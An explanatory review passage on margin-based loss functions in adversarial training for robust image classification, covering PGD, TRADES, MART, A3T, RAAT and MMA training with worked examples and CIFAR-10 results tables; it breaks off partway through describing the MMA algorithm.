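# Margin-based loss functions in adversarial training for robust classification

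## What are adversarial training and margins?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a pixel change too small for a person to notice can change their answer. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. The most studied defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures instead of the originals.

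Margin-based losses are variations on adversarial training. A margin measures how far an example is from the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. Some of these losses use the margin to treat examples differently, whereas standard adversarial training counts every example equally.

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a small dataset of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. The attacker may change every number, but none by more than the perturbation budget, ε. The usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use for brightness.

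### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation nested inside another:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its true class and δ for the alteration to the image. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no entry of δ exceeds ε in size. The loss L is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted alteration that makes the loss largest, and in the outer minimisation the trainer chooses weights that keep even this largest loss small.

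For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random alteration within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and brings back any value that has left the budget:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε )

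The clipping is the projection. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both in units of 1/255. Suppose the alteration of one pixel value stands at +7 and its gradient is positive. The step takes it to +9 and the projection returns it to +8. Had the gradient been negative, the step would have taken it to +5 and the projection would have changed nothing. (A further clip keeps the pixel itself between 0 and 255.)

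The trainer then computes the loss on the altered image and updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient taken at the inner maximum is a descent direction for the whole nested objective, even though the worst alteration shifts whenever the weights do. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because neural networks aren't quite smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. The method requires more computation than ordinary training, since seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes through the network to every update.

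### Cross-entropy and TRADES

The loss inside the objective is usually cross-entropy. A network gives each class k a raw score, the logit z_k, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Cross-entropy is then −ln p_y, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. Standard adversarial training uses this loss in the min-max objective and weights every example equally.

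The main alternative is TRADES. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives it by splitting a classifier's error under attack into its error on clean images and its boundary error, which is the share of images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Reducing one can increase the other. The paper's toy example divides a line into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but an attacker can fool it at every point. Always predicting the same class gives an error rate of one half, which no attack can increase.

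TRADES has one term for each kind of error:

−ln p_y(x) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here x′ ranges over the images within the budget and β is a weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k), is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. The second term does not include the true class, so PGD searches for the altered image whose prediction differs most from the clean prediction, whether or not the clean prediction was right.

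The weight β controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Their best-known setting, β = 6, gave 84.9% on clean images and 56.6% under the same attack on a larger network.

Three invented images show how the two losses behave. There are three classes, with the true class listed first. For simplicity, both losses use the same altered version of each image, though in practice the altered version would depend on the loss.

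| Image | Clean probabilities | Altered probabilities | Standard loss | TRADES loss (β = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, secure | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| B, borderline | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| C, misclassified | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.75, 0.10 | 1.90 | 1.65 |

For B, the standard loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. The clean term of the TRADES loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.51. The divergence is 0.60 ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.50) + 0 = 0.09, and six times that is 0.54, so the TRADES loss is 0.51 + 0.54 = 1.05.

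C's standard loss is nearly twelve times A's. Under TRADES the ratio is below five, partly because the divergence term does not depend on the label. That term contributes 0.54 for B and 0.44 for C, whose prediction was already wrong and moved less.

Even standard adversarial training gives some examples more influence than others. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) writes out the gradient of cross-entropy in full. This gradient acts on the true class's logit with strength 1 − p_y, which on the altered images is 0.15 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.85 for C. Other things equal, C pushes its true logit upward almost six times as hard as A does. A loss that gives C's term extra weight adds to the emphasis C already gets from cross-entropy.

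### Three margins

The word "margin" has three meanings in this literature, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about robustness.

The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and it has no upper limit.

The probability margin is the model's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class, so it lies between −1 and 1. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses it to sort examples. Those with large positive margins are safe, those with small positive margins are near the decision boundary, and those with negative margins are misclassified.

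The input-space margin is a distance between images rather than between scores. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the size of the "shortest successful perturbation", the smallest change to the input that makes the classifier err. The margin is zero for an image the classifier already gets wrong.

Softmax ties the logit margin to the probabilities. The ratio of two probabilities equals the exponential of the difference between their logits, so the logit margin is the logarithm of the true class's probability over the highest other one. For the sample images this gives:

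| Image | Probability margin, clean → altered | Logit margin, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 → 0.75 | 3.46 → 2.14 |
| B | 0.30 → −0.10 | 0.69 → −0.22 |
| C | −0.30 → −0.60 | −0.69 → −1.61 |

The logit margin and the probability margin always have the same sign, but images with the same logit margin can have different probability margins. An image with probabilities (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) has the same logit margin as the clean B, 0.69, but its probability margin is 0.25 instead of 0.30 because the third class has a higher probability.

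A classifier withstands every attack of size ε on an image exactly when that image's input-space margin is larger than ε. Image B's margin is at most ε, since an alteration within the budget fools the classifier. The table shows only that one attack on image A failed, and a better one might succeed, so A's margin could also be at most ε.

### From logits to distances

For a linear model, the relation between score and distance is exact. With two classes, the score is s = w·x + b, the first class's logit minus the second's. For an image of the first class, s is the logit margin. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, the strongest attack lowers every coordinate with a positive weight and raises every coordinate with a negative weight, each by the full ε. This reduces the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

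Let w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0 and x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4). The score is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. With ε = 0.1, the worst alteration changes x to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), which lowers the score to 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.75. The drop of 0.35 is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5). The input-space margin is the ε an attacker would need to bring the score to zero, which is 1.1/3.5, or about 0.31.

The same sum explains why tiny changes to an image can shift a classifier's score so much. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 coordinates. If the weights average just 0.01 in size, their absolute values add up to about 31, and a budget of 8/255 can move the score by nearly 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% when they moved every pixel by a quarter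 of its range in the worst direction.

For a linear model, the inner maximum of the min-max objective has a formula, so adversarial training becomes ordinary training in which every margin is first reduced by ε times the sum of absolute weights. Training can offset this reduction by increasing the scores or by shrinking that sum. Multiplying all the weights by ten does not improve robustness. In the example above, the score becomes 11 and the sum becomes 35, so the input-space margin is still 0.31.

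A neural network has no single set of weights between pixels and score, and its slope varies from place to place. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a counterpart of the linear result. For a correctly classified image and a per-pixel budget, the answer cannot change if, for every wrong class j,

z_y − z_j > ε × (the largest value of ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁ within the budget)

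The quantity in brackets is the steepest rate at which the gap between the two logits can change near the image, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values, as in the linear case. Suppose the gap is 2 for every wrong class. If the rate never exceeds 40, a budget of 8/255 can reduce the gap by at most 1.25, so the prediction cannot change. If the rate can reach 100, the same budget could reduce the gap by up to 3.1, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

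A large logit margin alone therefore doesn't show that an image is far from the decision boundary. Croce and Hein point out that multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't change any decision. Doubling the logits of the clean image B, for example, would raise its logit margin from 0.69 to 1.39 and its probability margin from 0.30 to 0.59 without moving the decision boundary.

The condition is exact for linear classifiers but only sufficient for networks. An image that fails it may still be robust, because the steepest slope might lie where no attack would pass. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) gives a coarser version with Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast each logit can change anywhere. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents a guarantee of this kind as a basic result.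 *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) divides the logit gap by the slope at the image itself, which takes less computation. This gives an estimate rather than a guarantee, and Ding and colleagues object that such local information often misjudges the distance.

Within a single network, the logit margin is more informative in practice than the theory alone would suggest. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated the input-space margin of all 10,000 test images for a range of adversarially trained models, using an attack that seeks the smallest successful change. For most models, the logit margin ranked the images in largely the same order as the input-space margin, with correlations of up to 0.86. Two CIFAR-10 models were exceptions, including one from Ding and colleagues' method, which trains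 the input-space margin directly. A small logit margin therefore usually indicates a fragile image. However, the finding concerns rankings within a single model and does not justify comparing raw logit margins between differently trained networks.

### How researchers measure robustness

A trained model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. The attack is named because a stronger one might cause more errors, so robust accuracy under any one attack is an upper limit on the true figure.

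PGD can be too weak in just this way. Croce and Hein trace its failures to the fixed step size and to cross-entropy itself, whose gradient vanishes when the network is almost certain of the true class. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and climbs the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure climbing a ratio of logit differences, which rescaling the logits cannot affect;
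- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Two networks recur in the experiments. ResNet-18 is a small network of 18 layers, with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) provides a baseline for standard adversarial training at 8/255. ResNet-18 reached 82.5% clean accuracy, 53.6% under ten-step PGD and 48.5% under AutoAttack, while WideResNet-34-10 reached 86.1%, 56.6% and 52.2%. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack alone lowered measured accuracy by four or five points.

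These settings remain in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports results for the same two networks at the same budget. But they are far from the best results. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is a much larger network, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% under AutoAttack. Across the CIFAR-10 models in that survey with a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy still averaged 7.6 points below that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

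Training length also complicates nearly every comparison between losses. Training for longer rarely hurts an ordinary model, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it does hurt an adversarially trained one. Their CIFAR-10 model reached a robust accuracy of 56.8% under ten-step PGD shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on the training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets, and with TRADES as well as standard adversarial training.

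The simplest fix is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network saved when its robust accuracy peaked. With early stopping, standard adversarial training matched the 56.6% that TRADES had reported. Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop, which slightly inflates the result, but TRADES had also depended on early stopping. When they reran it, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4% at the end of training. The choice of when to stop changed robust accuracy by six to eight points, far more than the choice between these two losses, which made almost no difference.

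## How does a loss single out misclassified examples?

Strictly defined, an adversarial example is an altered image that the network gets wrong although it gets the original right. An image like C, which the network misclassifies even unaltered, therefore cannot have one. Standard adversarial training attacks such images anyway and treats the results like any other training example. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) examined whether this matters and used their findings to design a loss called MART, for misclassification-aware adversarial training.

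### The 13% experiment

They first trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 by standard adversarial training, with ten PGD steps and the usual budget of 8/255. It classified 87% of the unaltered training images correctly. The other 13%, about 6,500 images, formed the misclassified set. For comparison, they took the same number of correctly classified images.

They then retrained the network several times. Each time they changed the treatment of one set, kept ten-step PGD for the other images, and measured accuracy on the test images under a 20-step PGD attack.

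| Change during training | Made to the misclassified set | Made to the correct set |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the images unaltered | Robust accuracy falls sharply | Falls slightly |
| Attack with a single gradient step | Hardly changes | Tends to fall |
| Add a KL term to the loss | Rises clearly | Rises less |

The KL term comes from TRADES. Wang, Zou and colleagues concluded that misclassified images need some alteration, but that a weak attack is enough. The loss applied to the altered images matters much more than the strength of the attack.

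Because the two sets are the same size, the difference in effect can't come from changing more images. But images that a trained network still gets wrong are also likely to be unusual or ambiguous, while a set of correctly classified images includes many easy ones. The experiment therefore shows that this 13% matters more than another 13%, but not that misclassification itself is the reason.

### From an error count to a loss

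The derivation starts from what training would ideally reduce, the number of images that the network gets wrong under attack. Let h(x) be the class the network predicts for x, and let x′ be the worst permitted alteration of x. The indicator 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In standard adversarial training, each image then contributes

1[h(x′) ≠ y]

For a misclassified image, this is hard to bring down. Leaving the image alone is one of the permitted alterations, so the indicator stays at 1 until the network learns to classify the original. MART therefore adds a second, more modest demand, that the attack should not change the prediction:

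1[h(x′) ≠ y] + 1[h(x) ≠ h(x′)]

For a correctly classified image, h(x) = y, so the two indicators are identical. The second would only count the same error again, and MART drops it. A third indicator, which equals 1 only for misclassified images, combines both cases in one expression:

1[h(x′) ≠ y] + 1[h(x) ≠ h(x′)] · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

Image A contributes 0 because the attack fails. B contributes 1 because the attack succeeds on an image the network had classified correctly. C also contributes 1 because the attack leaves its prediction at the second class. If the attack had changed that prediction to the third class, C would contribute 2.

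Gradient descent cannot minimise this count, because an indicator is flat everywhere except where it jumps. MART replaces each indicator with a smooth stand-in:

- For 1[h(x′) ≠ y] it uses boosted cross-entropy, −ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)). The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second grows with the probability of the leading wrong class.
- For 1[h(x) ≠ h(x′)] it uses KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ).
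- For 1[h(x) ≠ y] it uses 1 − p_y(x), the probability that the network gives to all the wrong classes on the clean image.

The full loss for one image is

−ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

where λ sets the strength of the last term. To find x′, MART runs PGD on ordinary cross-entropy, exactly as standard adversarial training does.

Wang, Zou and colleagues justify the boost by saying that altered images need a stronger classifier, and they describe it as "just a simple boost that works well in our experiments". The boost does not follow from the split between correct and misclassified images.

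The weight 1 − p_y(x) is a soft version of a yes-or-no condition. Because it varies smoothly with the network's parameters, training can reduce the last term either by bringing the two predictions together or by raising the true class's probability on the clean image. However, the weight measures low confidence rather than error. With the true class listed first, a correctly classified image with probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) gets a weight of 0.60, while a misclassified one with (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) gets only 0.55.

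### What each term contributes

With λ = 5, the three sample images give:

| Image | Cross-entropy | Boost | Weighted KL term | MART loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, secure | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| B, borderline | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 1.79 |
| C, misclassified | 1.90 | 1.39 | 0.26 | 3.54 |

(The rounded parts of C's loss add up to 3.55.) For C, the boost is −ln(1 − 0.75) = 1.39. The KL divergence of 0.074, multiplied by 5 and by the weight of 0.70, gives 0.26. The boost therefore adds more than five times as much to C's loss as the term meant to single out misclassified images.

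The weight never exceeds 1, so it can only shrink the KL term. Without the weight, that term would be 0.26 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.37 for C. The weight removes 95% of A's term but only 30% of C's, so C's loss is 12.6 times A's instead of seven times. The ratio is 11.7 under standard training and 4.6 under TRADES with β = 6. In this example, MART gives misclassified images much more relative emphasis than TRADES does, but only slightly more than standard training.

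A loss affects training through its gradients, so its size is only a rough guide to its influence. Cross-entropy pushes down the logit of each wrong class with a strength equal to that class's probability. The gradient of the boost adds an equal push on the leading wrong class's logit, 0.10 for A and 0.75 for C. This doubles the push on that logit for every image, secure or misclassified, and leaves the ratio between images unchanged. Most of the extra weight on misclassified images comes from the KL term, even though that term is smaller.

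Unlike TRADES, MART applies cross-entropy to the altered image, so it doesn't reward clean accuracy directly. The clean image affects the loss only through the last term.

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) object in *A3T* that MART's KL term, like TRADES, reinforces wrong predictions as well as right ones. For image C, pulling the altered prediction towards the clean one would raise the true class's probability from 0.15 to 0.30, but the wrong class would still lead with 0.60.

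### MART's original results

The main comparison used WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The attacks included 20-step PGD and C&W (Carlini and Wagner), which here uses PGD to reduce the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class. "Best" is the network saved at its peak robust accuracy, and "last" is the network at the end of training. All figures are percentages.

| Loss | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | C&W, best | C&W, last |
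|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.3 | 52.7 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 48.5 |
| TRADES | 84.2 | 56.4 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| MART | 84.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 | 54.6 | 54.5 |

Under PGD, MART was 5.9 points more accurate than standard training at the best checkpoint and 8.1 points more accurate at the last. Robust overfitting lowered MART's accuracy by 1.2 points between those checkpoints, compared with 3.4 for standard training. MART's clean accuracy was about three points lower than standard training's and equal to that of TRADES.

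Part of MART's lead reflects a weak baseline. Pang and colleagues got 56.6% from standard training on the same network, and against that figure MART's lead at the best checkpoint is closer to two points than six, although their ten-step attack is slightly easier to withstand.

The gain was smaller on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 94.6% to 96.5% with a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 benefits more because it is harder and leaves more misclassified images during training. They also trained a WideResNet with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, using another network's predictions as labels. MART reached 65.0% under 20-step PGD, compared with 63.1% for a method that uses the TRADES loss on the same data, but MART's clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

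A defence can appear robust because its gradients mislead the attack, a problem known as gradient masking. Wang, Zou and colleagues checked MART for three signs of it and found none. Multi-step attacks caused more errors than single-step ones, attacks with access to the network caused more errors than attacks prepared on a different network, and SPSA, which needs no gradients, did no better than PGD. However, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found moderate gradient masking in MART and no systematic gain over standard training under stronger attacks.

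### Which part of MART matters?

Wang, Zou and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the loss, using ResNet-18 with λ = 6 and a 20-step PGD attack. Removing the KL divergence, the weight or both clearly reduced robust accuracy. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL divergence helped mainly after epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), when it limited overfitting. Replacing boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy also reduced robust accuracy substantially. Applying the boosted loss to clean images instead of altered ones led to severe overfitting. Generating the attacks with KL instead of cross-entropy did not help, which fits the finding that the choice of attack matters little.

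They also varied λ from 0.5 to 50, and MART was both more robust and less sensitive to the setting than TRADES.

Another test shows only that applying the weighted KL term to more training images improves robust accuracy. The researchers applied the term to none, half, three quarters and all of the images, and robust accuracy rose steadily. They interpreted this as support for distinguishing misclassified images from correct ones, but they chose the images at random, so the test can't show whether that distinction helps.

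Altinisik and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much of MART's gain comes from the boost. They retrained MART on WideResNet-34-10 with ordinary cross-entropy in place of the boosted version. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 56.3% at the best checkpoint and 52.2% at the last, compared with 58.6% and 57.4% for the original. Without the boost, MART therefore keeps 3.6 points of its 5.9-point lead over standard training at the best checkpoint, but only 2.9 of 8.1 points at the last. This split is approximate because the runs come from different papers, although the training schedules match.

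So the weighted KL term matters more in practice than its small share of the loss suggests. Giving some images in it even more weight seems to gain little. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) multiplied MART's KL term by an additional weight based on each image's closeness to the decision boundary, and this had little effect.

### Attacking misclassified images in the opposite direction

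MART changes the loss and keeps the attack the same, whereas accuracy-aware adversarial training (A3T), by Altinisik and colleagues, keeps the loss and changes the attack. They argue that attacking a misclassified image lowers clean accuracy. The image is already on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and an attack that raises its loss pushes it further among images of another class. A network with enough capacity will then bend its boundary around that image, which makes it less accurate on clean images.

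During the attack, A3T uses PGD to raise the loss for the label the network predicts, ŷ, instead of the true label y, while the weight update still uses y. The attack is therefore unchanged for correctly classified images, where ŷ = y, but it pushes misclassified images away from the wrong class.

A linear classifier with two classes shows how A3T differs from the standard attack. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂ − 1, with positive scores for the first class, and the point (0.3, 0.4) belongs to that class. Its score is −0.3, so the classifier gets it wrong. With a budget of 0.1, the standard attack moves the point to (0.2, 0.3), where the score is −0.5, while A3T moves it to (0.4, 0.5), where the score is −0.1. Altinisik and colleagues prove that, for any linear classifier trained with the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy), A3T places a misclassified example at least as close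 to the boundary as the standard attack does.

With two classes, moving away from the wrong class always means moving towards the right one, so the attack makes the image easier to classify correctly. With ten classes, the attack may instead push the image from one wrong class into another.

Altinisik and colleagues used WideResNet-34-10 to compare A3T with the version of MART that uses ordinary cross-entropy. The figures for standard training come from the MART paper.

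| Method | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.3 | 52.7 | 49.3 |
| MART without the boost | 84.2 | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| A3T | 89.0 | 54.6 | 52.4 |

A3T's clean accuracy was 4.7 points higher than MART's, but its best robust accuracy was 1.7 points lower. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.1%, which Altinisik and colleagues compared with a public leaderboard figure of 44.0% for standard training. Pang and colleagues' better-tuned baseline reached 52.2%, so A3T was no more robust than that baseline, though its clean accuracy was about three points higher.

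A variant called A3T+ adds softened labels and a separate perturbation size for each image. It reached 87.8% accuracy on clean images and 55.6% under AutoAttack. Customised adversarial training, an existing method, has the same two additions but uses the usual attack. It reached 86.2% and 55.8% when Altinisik and colleagues reran it. Here too, the reversed attack improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged.

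A3T did not eliminate robust overfitting either. Its accuracy under PGD still fell by 2.2 points after the peak, and Altinisik and colleagues concluded that the treatment of misclassified images is not the main cause.

These results agree with the 13% experiment's finding that misclassified images do not need a strong attack. They are harder to reconcile with its other finding, that leaving these images unaltered sharply reduces robustness. Given that finding, one might expect altering the images in the helpful direction to reduce robustness sharply too, but it did not.

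### Separating borderline images as well

MART and A3T divide the training images into correctly classified and misclassified ones. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) further divides the correctly classified images into boundary and non-boundary samples. An image is a boundary sample if an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual, can make the network misclassify it.

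The motivating experiment by Wang, Ye and colleagues resembles MART's. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with misclassified images left unaltered, then reduced the alteration of either the boundary or the non-boundary samples to a tenth of the budget or to zero. Robustness fell sharply when they did this to non-boundary samples but barely changed when they did it to boundary samples, where a small alteration also improved clean accuracy. They infer that full-strength attacks on boundary samples complicate the decision boundary without teaching the network anything useful.

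However, the two groups probably differ greatly in size. Few images are likely to be closer to the boundary than a tenth of the perturbation budget, and changing how training treats a small group would have a small effect wherever its images lay. MART's experiment avoided this problem by comparing sets of equal size.

The resulting method, RAAT (robust alignment adversarial training), first runs the weakened attack on every image. If the attack fails, RAAT trains on the image altered with the full budget. If it succeeds, RAAT trains on the weakly altered version. The weakened attack nearly always succeeds on images that the network already misclassifies, so in the basic version they get the weak alteration too.

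RAAT also adds a consistency term for correctly classified images. RAAT randomly crops and flips an image to make two variants, attacks both, and blends the results in a random proportion. The term penalises any difference between the network's prediction for this blend and its predictions for the two unattacked variants, blended in the same proportion. This is meant to make predictions change gradually as the input changes, instead of staying fixed and then flipping.

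A second version, RAAT++, brings back MART's boosted cross-entropy and weighted KL term. The comparison below uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with each figure averaged over three runs. Cons-AT, an earlier method, penalises differences between predictions for two attacked variants of an image but does not treat boundary samples separately.

| Method | Clean | PGD-10 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9 | 51.8 | 48.5 |
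| TRADES | 79.7 | 52.1 | 49.3 |
| MART | 77.9 | 53.6 | 48.7 |
| Cons-AT | 83.4 | 53.2 | 49.4 |
| RAAT | 83.7 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| RAAT++ | 79.7 | 54.9 | 51.6 |

The table also gives results for MART rerun under common settings. Its lead over standard training shrinks to 1.8 points under PGD and 0.2 under C&W, and disappears under AutoAttack, while its clean accuracy is five points lower.

RAAT improves on standard training in every column, but its lead also narrows under AutoAttack. It scored 47.9% there, against 46.7% for standard training and 47.7% for Cons-AT. The gap to Cons-AT is no larger than the variation between runs, so most of the AutoAttack gain could come from the consistency term and little from treating boundary samples separately. However, Wang, Ye and colleagues report that each idea helps when added alone. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, RAAT scored 51.8% under AutoAttack and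 TRADES 51.9%, but RAAT's clean accuracy was 2.2 points higher.

They also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger method that averages the network's weights during training. On a close variant of ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.7% to 51.7%.

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned but Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, questions whether hard examples need more attention. It examined altered images that still fool a network after adversarial training. The network had already learned these images better than the ones it defended successfully, as measured by how consistently it perceives an image before and after the attack. On this view, the remaining errors do not come from giving hard examples too little weight, and a loss that gives them more could make the decision boundary worse.

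## How can training push the decision boundary away from each example?

RAAT trains on most images with the full perturbation budget and reduces it to a tenth for those close to the decision boundary. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, by Ding and colleagues, estimates the input-space margin of each training image and changes the network's weights to enlarge that margin, without using a common budget for all images.

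### The MMA objective

Let d(x) be the input-space margin of image x. MMA training aims to minimise

Σ over correctly classified images of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · Σ over misclassified images of the ordinary loss

where β balances the two sums and d_max is a cap on the margin. Each correctly classified image contributes the amount by which its margin falls short of the cap. If the cap is 12/255, an image with a margin of 2/255 contributes 10/255, while one with a margin of 15/255 contributes nothing. MMA doesn't try to enlarge the margin of a misclassified image. The network simply learns to classify the unaltered image.

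A support vector machine, the classic large-margin method for linear classifiers, maximises the smallest margin in the training set. MMA instead maximises the average margin, up to the cap, so a single very hard image can't determine the result.

### Why lowering the loss at the boundary enlarges the margin

Gradient descent requires the gradient of d(x) with respect to the weights, but d(x) is itself the result of a search. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the set being searched stays fixed. MMA searches among the alterations that make the network misclassify x, and that set changes with every update.

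Ding and colleagues solve this with the shortest successful perturbation, δ*. Let L be the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit, which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. L is negative where the network is right and zero on the decision boundary. Their main result is that a gradient step of suitable size that lowers L at δ* increases the margin. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take all alterations no longer than the current margin, d. The largest value of L among them is zero, and L reaches it at δ*.
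2. Suppose that δ* is the only one that reaches the boundary. L is then negative for all the others.
3. A small weight change that lowers L at δ* makes it negative there too. If the change is small enough, L doesn't rise to zero anywhere else in the set.
4. No alteration of length d or less now fools the network, so the margin is larger than d.

For smooth functions there is also a formula for the margin's gradient:

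∇_θ d = −c · ∇_θ L(δ*, θ)

The number c is positive and depends on how steeply L rises at the boundary. In one dimension, it is 1 divided by the slope. If L rises by 0.1 per unit of alteration, lowering it by 0.1 at δ* moves the boundary outward by one unit. (The paper's formula lacks the minus sign, but its derivation requires one.)

The formula requires δ* to be unique, and both L and the measure of length to be twice continuously differentiable near δ*. A matrix of their derivatives must also be invertible, so that δ* moves smoothly as the weights change. Most image classifiers fail the smoothness condition because they use ReLUs, units whose output has a kink at zero. The per-pixel measure of length fails it too. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove the weaker result that if δ* is unique and the weights are not at a local minimum, some direction in weight space lowers L at δ*,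 and a suitable step in that direction enlarges the margin.

Both results concern one image and its exact δ*. In practice, each update uses a batch of images and an attack only approximates δ*, so an update is not guaranteed to increase every image's margin.

### The algorithm

The gradient of L jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead, which made training unstable. MMA therefore uses a smooth version, the soft logit margin loss:

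ln( Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j) ) − z_y

The loss that MMA uses to search for the decision boundary is zero exactly when the true class has a probability of 0.5. No other class can then have a higher probability, so the search stops at the boundary or slightly before it. The distance that MMA enlarges is therefore a lower bound on the true margin. Cross-entropy has the same gradient direction as this loss, so MMA uses cross-entropy to update the weights.

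For each batch of training images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It separates the images that the network currently classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.
2. It attacks each correctly classified image with PGD, using the image's margin from the previous epoch as the budget.
3. It searches along the line from the clean image through the attacked one for the point where the true class's probability is 0.5. If the attack failed, the search continues outward, up to 1.05 times d_max.
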